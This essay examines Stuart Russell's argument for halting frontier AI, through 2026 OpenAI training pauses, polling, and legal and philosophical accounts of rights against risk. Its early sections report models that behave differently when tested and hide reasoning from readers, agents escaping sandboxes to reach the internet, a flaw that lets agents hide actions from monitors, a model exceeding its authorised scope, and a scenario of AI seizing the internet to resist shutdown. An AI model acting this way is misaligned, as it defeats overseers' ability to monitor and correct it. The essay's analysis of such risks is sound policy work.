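The first time was in August, after OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers had found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

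In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after stopping.

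The September stop was technically a small halt, not a pause, because OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI alone judged whether it had met that condition. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

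On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the third interruption. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI has extended its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result.

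| What OpenAI stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Part of its training, including its largest planned run | August | Run started 28 August; GPT-6 Astra released from 3 September |
| Training of its most capable models | Late September | Training resumed 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra released 17 November |

These events support a modest version of the claim. A leading company found some of its own work too dangerous to continue and accepted the expense of stopping. But each time, it repaired the safeguards or replaced the model and then continued as before. Its rivals also stayed in the field. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic and Google released new models in the same weeks, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

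Company leaders still say that they want to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, answers that they need nobody's approval to do so, as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports. He suspects that appeals for government intervention are really requests for protection from competitors. Amodei replies that a joint slowdown could break competition law unless the government grants a waiver. That is a fair point about a joint slowdown, but it does not explain why a company that believes its own warnings should carry on alone. Companies usually cite the race with their rivals. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

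### Public opinion

Voters could make a technology untenable even while customers kept buying it. Russell told Sinha that activating public opinion was probably the most effective strategy, because governments find it very hard to refuse a company offering to build a $50 billion data centre.

Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That does not reveal how many of them want it to stop. Two polls from 2025 came closer to Russell's proposal:

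- The Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.
- YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Eighty-seven per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans".

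The American figure of 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and people who would never accept it. Only the first group agrees with Russell. The 27-point gap between the two British results suggests that many people support a safety test but not a ban.

Campaigners for tighter control paid for both polls, and questions that mention proof of safety but no drawbacks are easy to agree with. Fewer respondents might have agreed if the questions had also mentioned delayed medicines or competition from China. People can also hold such views without changing what they do. In October 2025, the month the Future of Life Institute published its results, OpenAI reported that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

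The polls are still good evidence that a government adopting Russell's rule would not be acting against the public's wishes, but weak evidence that the public will force a government to adopt it. Opinion on nuclear power has been divided for thirty years, and in that time American voters have neither shut down the industry nor got it building quickly again.

### When there is no chance to stop afterwards

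Three of the meanings of "untenable" describe trial and error, in which people see a technology go wrong and then give it up. This requires that they can still give it up after it goes wrong. Russell expects that they may not be able to, because a capable AI system would have reason to avoid causing any catastrophe that left people able to recover and shut it down.

The takeover of the internet that Russell warned of in November 2026 would follow a lesser disaster. According to Mint, he imagined AI systems disabling air traffic control in the United States for several weeks, until the government lost patience and tried to take them offline. If the systems then seized the internet, he thought shutting it down could cost tens of trillions of dollars and kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed. Governments would then have every reason to stop AI but might be unable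 to bear the losses from doing so.

An off switch would help only if developers installed it beforehand. In *TI pioneer*, a late 2026 interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR's Novaator, Russell said that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever AI system. He thinks a working switch would need a cryptographic shutdown code that the system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself.

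A simple calculation shows how much depends on the kind of disaster that comes first. Suppose that recoverable disasters happen at an average rate of *a* per year and irreversible ones at a rate of *b*, and that each recoverable disaster leads governments to stop in time with probability *q*. If these values stay constant, the chance that people stop before an irreversible disaster is:

*qa* / (*qa* + *b*)

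If recoverable disasters are three times as common as irreversible ones, and half of the recoverable ones lead to a stop, the chance of stopping before an irreversible disaster is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Russell's argument implies that the chance falls as AI improves, because more capable systems would be better at avoiding the failures that serve as warnings.

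A defender of the prediction can reply that the warnings are coming now, from systems too weak to plan so far ahead. This is true of the Hugging Face incident, from which everyone recovered. But the response to a warning matters as much as the warning, and in 2026 OpenAI's responses lasted days or weeks. Time may also be short. In a podcast interview that Gardels quotes, Russell said that there is an earlier point of no return, after which developers will build uncontrollable systems before they can learn to control them. He said that most of the people he talks to believe it has already passed.

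Russell has long treated stopping as a choice people would have to make. In a New York Times essay, he wrote that if attempts at safe design failed, humanity would face a difficult choice between curtailing AI research and risking the loss of control (Russell, 2019). The biologists who put off experiments in 1974, and those who turned against mirror bacteria fifty years later, made a similar choice before anything had gone wrong. Britain and Germany gave up their passenger airships only after fatal crashes, and they could wait that long because the crashes killed dozens of people rather than everyone.

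## Whether humanity can hold a right to protect itself

Russell's fourth premise is that humanity is entitled to enforce its demand for safety. He came closest to calling this a right in February 2026, when he told Sinha that the companies think the human race is "not allowed to protect" itself if they cannot comply with a safety rule, and objected to that view. His objection implies that humanity has a right to stop developers who cannot show that their systems are safe. That month, in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he also described protection as something governments owe their people, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

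Russell asserts the right but does not explain who exactly holds it, whom it binds or what it allows the holder to do. Most rights belong to a person or an organisation that can go to court, and humanity is neither.

### Liberties, claims and powers

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for several different relations between two parties. Three of them matter here:

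- A liberty is the absence of a duty to refrain. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf are both at liberty to take it. Neither wrongs the other by getting there first, and neither has to hold back.
- A claim is a right that places a duty on someone else. A lender has a claim against the borrower, who must repay her.
- A power is the ability to change someone's legal position. A parliament uses one when it makes a legal product illegal.

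| Kind of right | What it would mean for AI | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Humanity does no wrong by stopping unsafe development | Humanity has no duty to leave developers alone, and they have no duty to stop |
| Claim | Developers must not endanger humanity | Developers owe humanity this duty |
| Power | Governments can outlaw unsafe development | Developers owe nothing new until a government acts, and must then obey |

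The position Russell attributes to the companies is ambiguous in the same way. "Not allowed" might mean that people would wrong the companies by stopping them, which denies the liberty. It might also mean that governments have no authority to pass a law stopping them, which denies the power. The power is hard to deny, since legislatures routinely outlaw dangerous products. An American company could argue in court that a particular law violated its constitutional rights, but companies have no general immunity from safety laws.

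A liberty alone would not help Russell much, because developers would be equally free to carry on. A claim alone would not be enough either, because having a claim does not by itself entitle the holder to enforce it. A lender may sue a borrower who does not pay, but she may not break into his house and take the money. Russell needs a claim to explain why developers do wrong by continuing without proof of safety, and a power so that somebody can enforce that claim. The same party need not hold both.

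### Each person's right to life

The simplest answer is that humanity's right is the sum of everyone's right to life. Each of about eight billion people has a claim not to be killed by others, and a developer who might kill everyone threatens all of these claims. This answer requires no new right. It also explains why the enthusiasm of a company's staff and customers is not enough to justify the risk. They may accept a risk to their own lives, but they can't accept one for everyone else, just as a test pilot can't accept a risk on behalf of the people in the houses below.

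This answer doesn't cover the loss of control Russell fears, which could leave everyone alive but powerless. Adding up individual rights also doesn't account for what is special about extinction. Suppose one technology kills 800 people a year, picked at random from the world's eight billion. Another has a one in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. Both give each person a one in 10 million annual risk of death, and both cause an average of 800 deaths a year. If only individual rights to life count, the two technologies seem equally bad. Anyone who thinks the second is worse needs a further reason, such as the value of humanity's continued existence.

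### Humanity as a group

The philosopher Joseph Raz set out the best-known conditions for a group right in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his account, a group has a right to something when:

1. people's interest in it is important enough to justify placing a duty on others;
2. it is a public good, meaning roughly that nobody can supply it to some members of the group and withhold it from the rest, and people want it as members of the group;
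3. no single member's interest in it would be enough to justify the duty.

Raz's example is national self-determination. One citizen's wish to live in a self-governing country is too weak a reason to oblige an empire to withdraw, but the same wish shared by millions may be strong enough.

Whether survival meets these conditions depends on what "survival" means. If it means staying alive, it fails the third condition, because one person's interest in not dying is enough to oblige others not to kill her. That right belongs to individuals, and calling it a group right adds nothing.

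The continuation of humanity after everyone now alive has died is a better candidate. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would then see little point in activities such as cancer research. If he is right, living people have a strong interest in humanity continuing after them. No one can provide this good to some people and withhold it from others. One person's interest in it is probably too weak to justify shutting down an industry, but the combined interests of billions might be strong enough. Keeping human beings in charge of their own future qualifies for similar reasons, since it resembles national self-determination on a larger scale.

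Raz's first condition is harder to meet. An interest justifies a duty only if it outweighs what the duty would make people give up, and the same billions of people also have an interest in the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. So even if everyone wants humanity to survive, it doesn't follow that developers must stop. That would depend on how large the danger is and how much people would lose if development stopped.

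One objection is that humanity is not an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company or a parliament can be an agent because it has procedures for forming views and acting on them. Humanity has no such procedures, and on some theories this means it cannot have rights. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that to have a right is to control another person's duty, by insisting on it or releasing them from it. Humanity can do neither, but nor can a baby, and most people think babies have rights. Raz requires only that the members of the group have interests. On Hohfeld's distinctions, only an agent can use a liberty or a power, but someone can have a claim without doing anything. Humanity could therefore have a claim against developers and still depend on others to enforce it.

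Another objection is that humanity has no common voice. People disagree about AI, and a dying patient might gladly accept a risk that a healthy person would not. Nobody can therefore demand a halt on humanity's behalf, but nobody can consent to the risk on its behalf either. This lack of a common voice supports developers if they may do anything until humanity objects, but it supports Russell if they may not endanger people without consent.

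States can create an institution to speak for humanity. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, rights to the minerals of the deep seabed belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica acts on its behalf. Humanity therefore already holds a legal right, but such a right can be weak without the support of the strongest states. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 its government began preparing to license deep-sea mining on its own.

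### States as trustees

A trustee has the power to buy and sell the property she manages, and the beneficiaries have a claim that she use that power for their good. If states are humanity's trustees, governments hold the power and people hold the claim, which is the combination Russell's premise requires. This view also makes the most sense of his remark about dereliction of duty, since only someone with a duty can neglect it.

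States clearly owe such a duty to their own citizens, but it is less obvious that they owe it to everyone. In his 2013 article "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity", the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that a state must at least consider the interests of foreigners whom its decisions affect. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, similarly described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. But the Court added that this idea only guides the interpretation of existing rules, so it does not create a new duty.

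The comparison with a trust supports Russell in one respect, because a trustee who bets the whole fund on a single venture has done wrong even if the venture pays off. But a trustee who never invests the money has also failed, so a critic of a halt can argue that governments owe people the cures that AI might produce. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. A court can remove a bad trustee, but no court can remove the government of the United States or China, the two states best placed to stop frontier AI and with the most to gain from winning the race to develop it.

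### Future people

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. One could argue that these people have a right to be born, or at least that someone should defend their interests.

People who do not exist yet can have claims on us in a limited sense. If a man buries a bomb that explodes in a hundred years, he wrongs the people it kills, even if none of them was alive when he buried it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted such rights in a 1974 essay, but only for people who will exist. Someone who is never born never has interests, so nobody can violate her rights. Feinberg concluded that if humanity let itself die out, this would be a tragedy but would not violate anyone's rights.

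A world in which people survive but lose control raises a different difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the people living under uncontrollable machines would be different individuals from those who would have lived after a halt. They could not complain that the developers had made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed, but they could still complain that they had been denied freedoms to which every person has a claim, since this requires no comparison with another life.

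Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, tried to avoid Parfit's problem by giving rights to each future generation as a group, whoever its members turn out to be. This works for pollution but not for extinction, after which there is no generation to hold the right. It is better to treat the people who might have lived as a reason to avoid extinction, perhaps a powerful one, than as holders of a right.

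### Jonas's argument that nobody may gamble with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York, thought a duty to preserve humanity needed no right-holder at all. He published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He had in mind mainly environmental damage, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

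1. Modern technology can change or end human life everywhere, and its effects often build up until nobody can reverse them. Earlier ethics dealt mostly with people who lived near one another at the same time.
2. People's ability to predict these effects has not kept up with their power to cause them. When so much is at stake, they should give a prediction of disaster more weight than a prediction of great benefit.
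3. Every action is partly a gamble, and often with things that belong to others. A leader may sometimes risk the nation's existence in war to prevent an equally terrible evil. Nobody may risk everything merely to improve a tolerable life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.
4. An individual may be entitled to choose death, but humanity may not choose it, because there is an unconditional duty that human beings continue to exist.

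Jonas concludes that no one may ever stake the existence of humanity, or what makes life genuinely human, on the outcome of an action. The hope that superintelligence will bring abundance is the kind of reason he rules out for taking such a risk. Because his principle protects genuinely human life as well as survival, it also covers a loss of control in which everyone survives.

Jonas's rule is stricter than any right in one respect. A person who has a right can usually waive it, so if every living person voted to take the gamble, it would no longer violate their rights to life. Jonas would still forbid it. He agreed that unborn people have no rights, and held that we owe the duty to the idea of humanity.

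Taken literally, Jonas's rule forbids too much. Even Russell's limit of one chance in 100 million a year would put humanity at risk, as would whatever chance Compton's physicists were prepared to accept in 1942. The rule needs a threshold below which a risk doesn't count, and Jonas gives none. Like the precautionary principle, it also can't settle whether to halt a technology if halting it would endanger humanity too.

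Other critics dispute the basis of Jonas's duty to preserve humanity. Jonas argues that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that a newborn baby's need for care is the clearest case of a fact that places a duty on anyone who sees it. Many philosophers deny that a duty can follow from facts about nature in this way. Karl-Otto Apel, a German contemporary, agreed that people must preserve humanity but based the duty on the norms that people accept whenever they argue seriously with each other. The South African philosopher David Benatar rejects the duty itself. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out. But he distinguishes between people ceasing to have children and people being killed, and he objects to the killing. The ordinary right to life is therefore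 a safer basis for Russell's premise than Jonas's duty, because people can accept that right without agreeing on whether humanity should go on for ever.

Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the necessary sacrifices, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better. If survival outweighs everything else, a government could use it to justify almost any coercion, so a right to protect humanity needs conditions on its use.

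### The right to life in international law

International law comes closest to recognizing a right of humanity to exist in the right it gives to smaller groups. The UN General Assembly declared in 1946 that genocide denies entire human groups the right to exist, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. But genocide requires an intent to destroy the group, which AI developers do not have. Each person's right to life is a more promising starting point because it can be violated through neglect.

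Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty from 1966, protects this right. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, the experts who monitor the treaty explain what it requires of governments:

- They must pass laws to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A government can break this duty even if nobody dies.
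- They must supervise companies whose work can kill people, such as private hospitals and transport firms.
- They must make sure that companies based in their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, when the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable.
- They should prepare for disasters, including huge cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

In Hohfeld's terms, each person has a claim against her government, which must use its powers over companies to protect her. If an American company's AI system threatened lives in Kenya, the United States would have to act.

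These duties have limits. The Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state, and governments will disagree about whether a halt meets that standard. Its general comments are influential but not legally binding. The United States has long maintained that the treaty requires it to protect only people within its territory, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

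The UN Human Rights Committee has tried to restrain a whole technology before. In *General Comment 14* (1984), it treated nuclear weapons as a threat to the right to life and called for a ban on making, testing and possessing them. The countries that had these weapons kept them. The 2018 comment has since replaced the 1984 comment.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States also have duties to one another. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in the United States. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

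In its 2025 opinion, the Court applied the resulting duty to the climate. States must do what they reasonably can to prevent significant environmental harm, but they are not at fault simply because harm occurs. They must regulate private operators, enforce the rules, assess risks in advance and, where necessary, consult other states. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes that a state may break international law by regulating companies inadequately. States also owe this duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes, so a state can object to a breach even if it has not suffered special damage.

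This is quite close to what Russell wants from governments. Two features of the opinion help his case. The Court said that the more probable and serious a harm is, the more a state must do to prevent it, and extinction is as serious as a harm can be. It also said that a state fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of a risk, even when the science is uncertain.

It is unclear how far the Court's reasoning extends to AI. The Court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment, and an AI system that took control of people might leave the environment unharmed. Lawyers could reply that the duty grew out of the more general rule in the Albanian case, which did not concern pollution. A bigger difficulty is that scientists do not agree that AI might end humanity, whereas the Court demanded strict care over the climate because that risk is "indisputably established". Advisory opinions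 are also not binding, and individuals can bring a claim against a state only if a treaty or other legal instrument entitles them to.

### Why self-defence fits badly

People who speak of humanity protecting itself may have self-defence in mind. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if it is extremely dangerous. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an attack, but those who allow it generally require that the attack be imminent. The right also belongs to states. The most advanced developers are in the United States, whose government can regulate them by ordinary law without invoking self-defence.

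An individual's right to self-defence is no better as a model. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an attacker who threatens imminent death or serious injury. A developer who may cause a disaster in several years does not meet this description.

The International Court of Justice came close to recognising a right of survival in 1996, when it considered the legality of nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence if its survival were at stake. Such a right would belong to a single state, which might endanger everyone else by exercising it.

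### Whether states are already obliged to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might end humanity. They start from the precautionary principle as the Rio Declaration words it. States have written it into treaties on the climate, the oceans and chemicals, and Druzin and colleagues contend that it is now a general principle of international law. They also argue that courts have built precaution into the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people. Governments must license and supervise dangerous activities like this, and Druzin and colleagues see no reason to treat AI differently.

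Every main step of this argument is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues report many of the objections themselves.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The climate opinion strengthens it somewhat, since the Court called precaution part of the care that states must take. But the Court treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules.

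The precautionary principle also does not clearly place the burden of proof on developers, which matters greatly for Russell's first premise. Druzin and colleagues think regulators should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the products' possible harms, but they concede that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

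The right-to-life cases are less helpful than they first appear. In the Turkish case, experts had warned the authorities about methane two years before the explosion. When a London family complained in the 1990s that police had failed to stop a teacher who shot two of them, the European Court asked whether the police should have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for threats to society at large. They point out that the UN Human Rights Committee has since considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Australian islanders in 10 to 15 years. However, the Committee found that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life.

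Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, their argument establishes a duty to regulate without settling what the regulation should be. International human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, and governments have some freedom in how they protect people. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes a little closer to requiring a halt. It requires its members to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they think incompatible with human rights, but lets them decide against one.

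Russell's fourth premise requires no such duty, only that governments be permitted to stop unsafe development, and the law on this is much clearer. When France banned asbestos in the 1990s, Canada, a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization and lost. The organisation's appeal judges held in 2001 that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that halted AI development on its own territory could make the same argument without proving that most researchers share Russell's fears.

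## When people may be stopped from endangering others

A government with the power to outlaw an activity still needs a good enough reason to use it. Russell's reason is that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth "without our permission", according to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*. In a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the player's chance of dying is one in six, or about 17 per cent, which is within the range Russell attributes to the heads of the companies.

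### What makes Russian roulette wrong

Russell complains of both a large risk and a lack of consent. Three examples help to separate the two:

- A woman plays alone. The risk is as large as ever, but she has agreed to it and endangers nobody else.
- A man aims a revolver with 100 million chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The risk is tiny, but he still does wrong.
- A train passes a man walking beside the line. His risk is just as small, and nobody asked him either, but hardly anyone objects.

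A large risk can be acceptable if the people exposed to it consent. Without their consent, a small risk can still be acceptable if it serves a good purpose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that mining and railways may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough empty chambers. He added that people may still think mining and railways valuable enough to allow.

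Forcing someone to play Russian roulette exposes them to a large risk without their consent and for no worthwhile purpose. Russell's comparison of AI development to this is fair about the lack of consent, and about the size of the risk if the estimates are right. But AI development does have a worthwhile purpose, since it could bring real benefits, such as the drug discovery that The Straits Times mentions. Developers could therefore answer him by showing that the risk is small enough for the benefits to justify it.

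Who benefits also matters. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) asks who faces a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company has all three. Unlike a man who aims a gun at a stranger, he may die with everyone else, but he chose to take the risk and may become very rich. A farmer who has never been online faces the same risk, has no say in it and has so far gained little.

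### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Nozick thought the only legitimate state was a minimal one that protects people against force, theft and fraud, so his theory is a demanding test for any prohibition. If the theory permits a halt, libertarians can't easily dismiss the idea as an abuse of government.

He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her consent. If they cross it without her consent, there are two possible policies. One is to permit the crossing as long as they compensate her fully, which means leaving her no worse off than if they had not crossed. The other is to prohibit it and punish them even if they pay. Nozick gives several reasons for prohibiting some crossings:

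- Money may be unable to make up for some injuries.
- Some acts frighten people even if they expect full compensation. A man might envy a neighbour who broke his arm and collected $2,000. But if someone warned him that he might break his arm next month and pay him $2,000, he would spend the month in dread. Others would share the fear and get nothing for it, because nobody broke their arms.
- Someone who takes first and pays later keeps all the gains from the deal. If he had asked beforehand, the other person could have bargained for a share.

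Prohibiting every infringement of other people's rights would go too far, because people have accidents and can't always tell whom they will affect. Nozick would allow some acts without prior consent if they cause no general fear, asking first would be impossible or very expensive, and the benefits are great. He admits he has no precise rule for how great the benefits must be.

Risk makes the problem harder, because it is unclear how small a chance of harm still violates a right. A theorist could multiply the probability by the severity of the harm and set a limit. But in the tradition Nozick works in, stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no principled place to put such a limit. He lists three possible rules for a risky act:

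- Prohibit it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- Allow it if the person pays those he actually harms.
- Allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk.

### Extinction leaves nobody to compensate

A company can't pay its victims after human extinction, because no victims, courts or company would remain. Nozick suggests that if nothing can compensate for death, the next best arrangement may be to pay everyone exposed to the risk.

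A rough calculation gives an idea of the price. When American officials judge safety rules, they typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, a one in 10 million chance of death is worth a dollar. Paying eight billion people at this rate would cost:

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $8 quadrillion |
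| 1% | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | $800 million |

A large AI company could afford to pay for the tiny risks that Russell would tolerate, but even a 1 per cent risk would cost about seven times the world's annual economic output. This way of pricing risk becomes unreliable as the risk grows, because a person who accepts a dollar for a one in 10 million chance of death might not accept $1 million for a one in ten chance. It also doesn't include a price for the end of humanity itself.

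Companies could reply that they already compensate people with free chatbots and the prospect of new medicines. The chatbots have some value to their users, but many people don't use them, and the hope of a medicine that nobody has discovered yet is not compensation.

If the risk is substantial, then, prohibition is the only one of Nozick's three rules that a government could apply. He also considers risks of unknown size. In his imagined stateless society, some people punish wrongdoers by their own methods. He suggests that others might prohibit such a method because they know it is dangerous, or because they do not know that it is safe. The second ground is close to Russell's burden of proof, although Nozick was writing about private justice, not machines.

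### Who compensates the people who have to stop

Nozick thinks that those who prohibit a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those who must give it up. He uses this idea to justify the minimal state, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. Private enforcement exposes neighbours to violence, or at least the fear of it, so the dominant protection agency may forbid such enforcement but must compensate the people it restricts.

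His everyday example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive, they must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. A woman who stops someone from playing Russian roulette on her owes him no compensation, and neighbours who stop a factory owner from using a cheap but dangerous process owe him none either. The driver is owed compensation because almost everyone drives and a person who can't is at a serious disadvantage, whereas the factory owner loses only his most profitable option.

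An AI company resembles the factory owner. During a halt it could still sell its existing models or build narrower ones, so on Nozick's principle neither the company nor its investors could claim compensation. Some users might have a better claim if the government also withdrew existing services. A blind man who relies on an AI system to describe his surroundings, for example, would lose something important through no fault of his own. He would keep the system if the halt covered only the training of new models.

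Nozick concedes that the answer can depend on how one describes an activity. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and the factory's process as a dangerous way of earning a living, and other people are allowed to have fun and earn a living. An AI company could likewise say that it is just doing business, but a halt would close only one line of business.

### Hansson's right not to face risks from others

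Nozick starts from rights against harm and struggles to extend them to risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) instead proposes that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and then asks when other considerations may override that right.

Hansson rejects the usual method of risk analysis, which adds up the expected harms and benefits to everyone. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas causes 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

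People usually defend such calculations by arguing that random effects even out over many decisions. This works for road safety, where officials can predict fairly well how many lives a rule will save each year. Hansson points out that it fails for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, which good luck elsewhere cannot offset. The argument fails for extinction for the same reason.

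He reaches his own rule by improving simpler ones:

1. A risk is acceptable if greater benefits outweigh it. This lets one person endanger another for his own gain.
2. The benefits must go to the person who runs the risk. This would end nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her.
3. People may also run the same risk together if each of them gains from the arrangement. Drivers can accept danger from one another, but a woman who lives near one factory and buys the products of another has no such exchange to point to.
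4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This covers the factories, but also a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be alone.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the advantages.

Anyone defending the AI companies under Hansson's final rule would have to explain to the farmer why she should run the risk. Overall economic growth would not be enough if little of it reached her. Drivers expose each other to similar risks, but she can't expose the companies to a comparable risk in return, so her share of the benefits would have to justify the one she runs. Cheap medicine and better harvests might justify a risk of one in 100 million, but hardly one in ten.

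Hansson also says that good reasons for imposing a risk override the right without cancelling it. So a company with good reasons could still owe people something, such as further work to reduce the danger.

### The paralysis problem

Driving endangers pedestrians, and flying endangers people who live under the flight path. Almost none of them have agreed to the risk. If a right against risk forbids all this, it forbids ordinary life. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Hansson admits that a strict version of the right would make society impossible. Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't solve the problem, because anyone could then veto anyone else's driving or heating. Asking what people would agree to in fair conditions doesn't solve it either, because cautious people and gamblers would choose different rules.

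In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), the philosopher Sune Holm examines two replies to this problem. The first is that a risk violates rights only above a certain threshold, and the second is that people may sometimes infringe a right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis problem seems fatal to the right against risk-imposition without a good account of the threshold.

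Thresholds are difficult partly because small risks add up. If a law let each AI company run a one in 10 million annual risk of extinction, twenty companies could together impose an annual risk of one in 500,000. The limit would have to apply to the whole industry, and someone would have to divide it among the companies. Requiring people to compensate those they put at risk would make every driver owe a tiny sum to everyone he passes, and collecting the money would cost far more than it was worth.

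Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* takes a rights-based approach that also counts the rights of the people who impose risks. A ban on driving would protect pedestrians but make it much harder for everyone, including them, to work, travel and reach a hospital. This helps explain why the right to safety does not always take priority.

The paralysis problem also raises a more specific difficulty for Russell. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people worldwide each year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Russell's suggested limit for AI is one in 100 million, about 14,000 times stricter. A developer could reasonably ask why people who accept the risk of traffic should hold his company to a much stricter standard.

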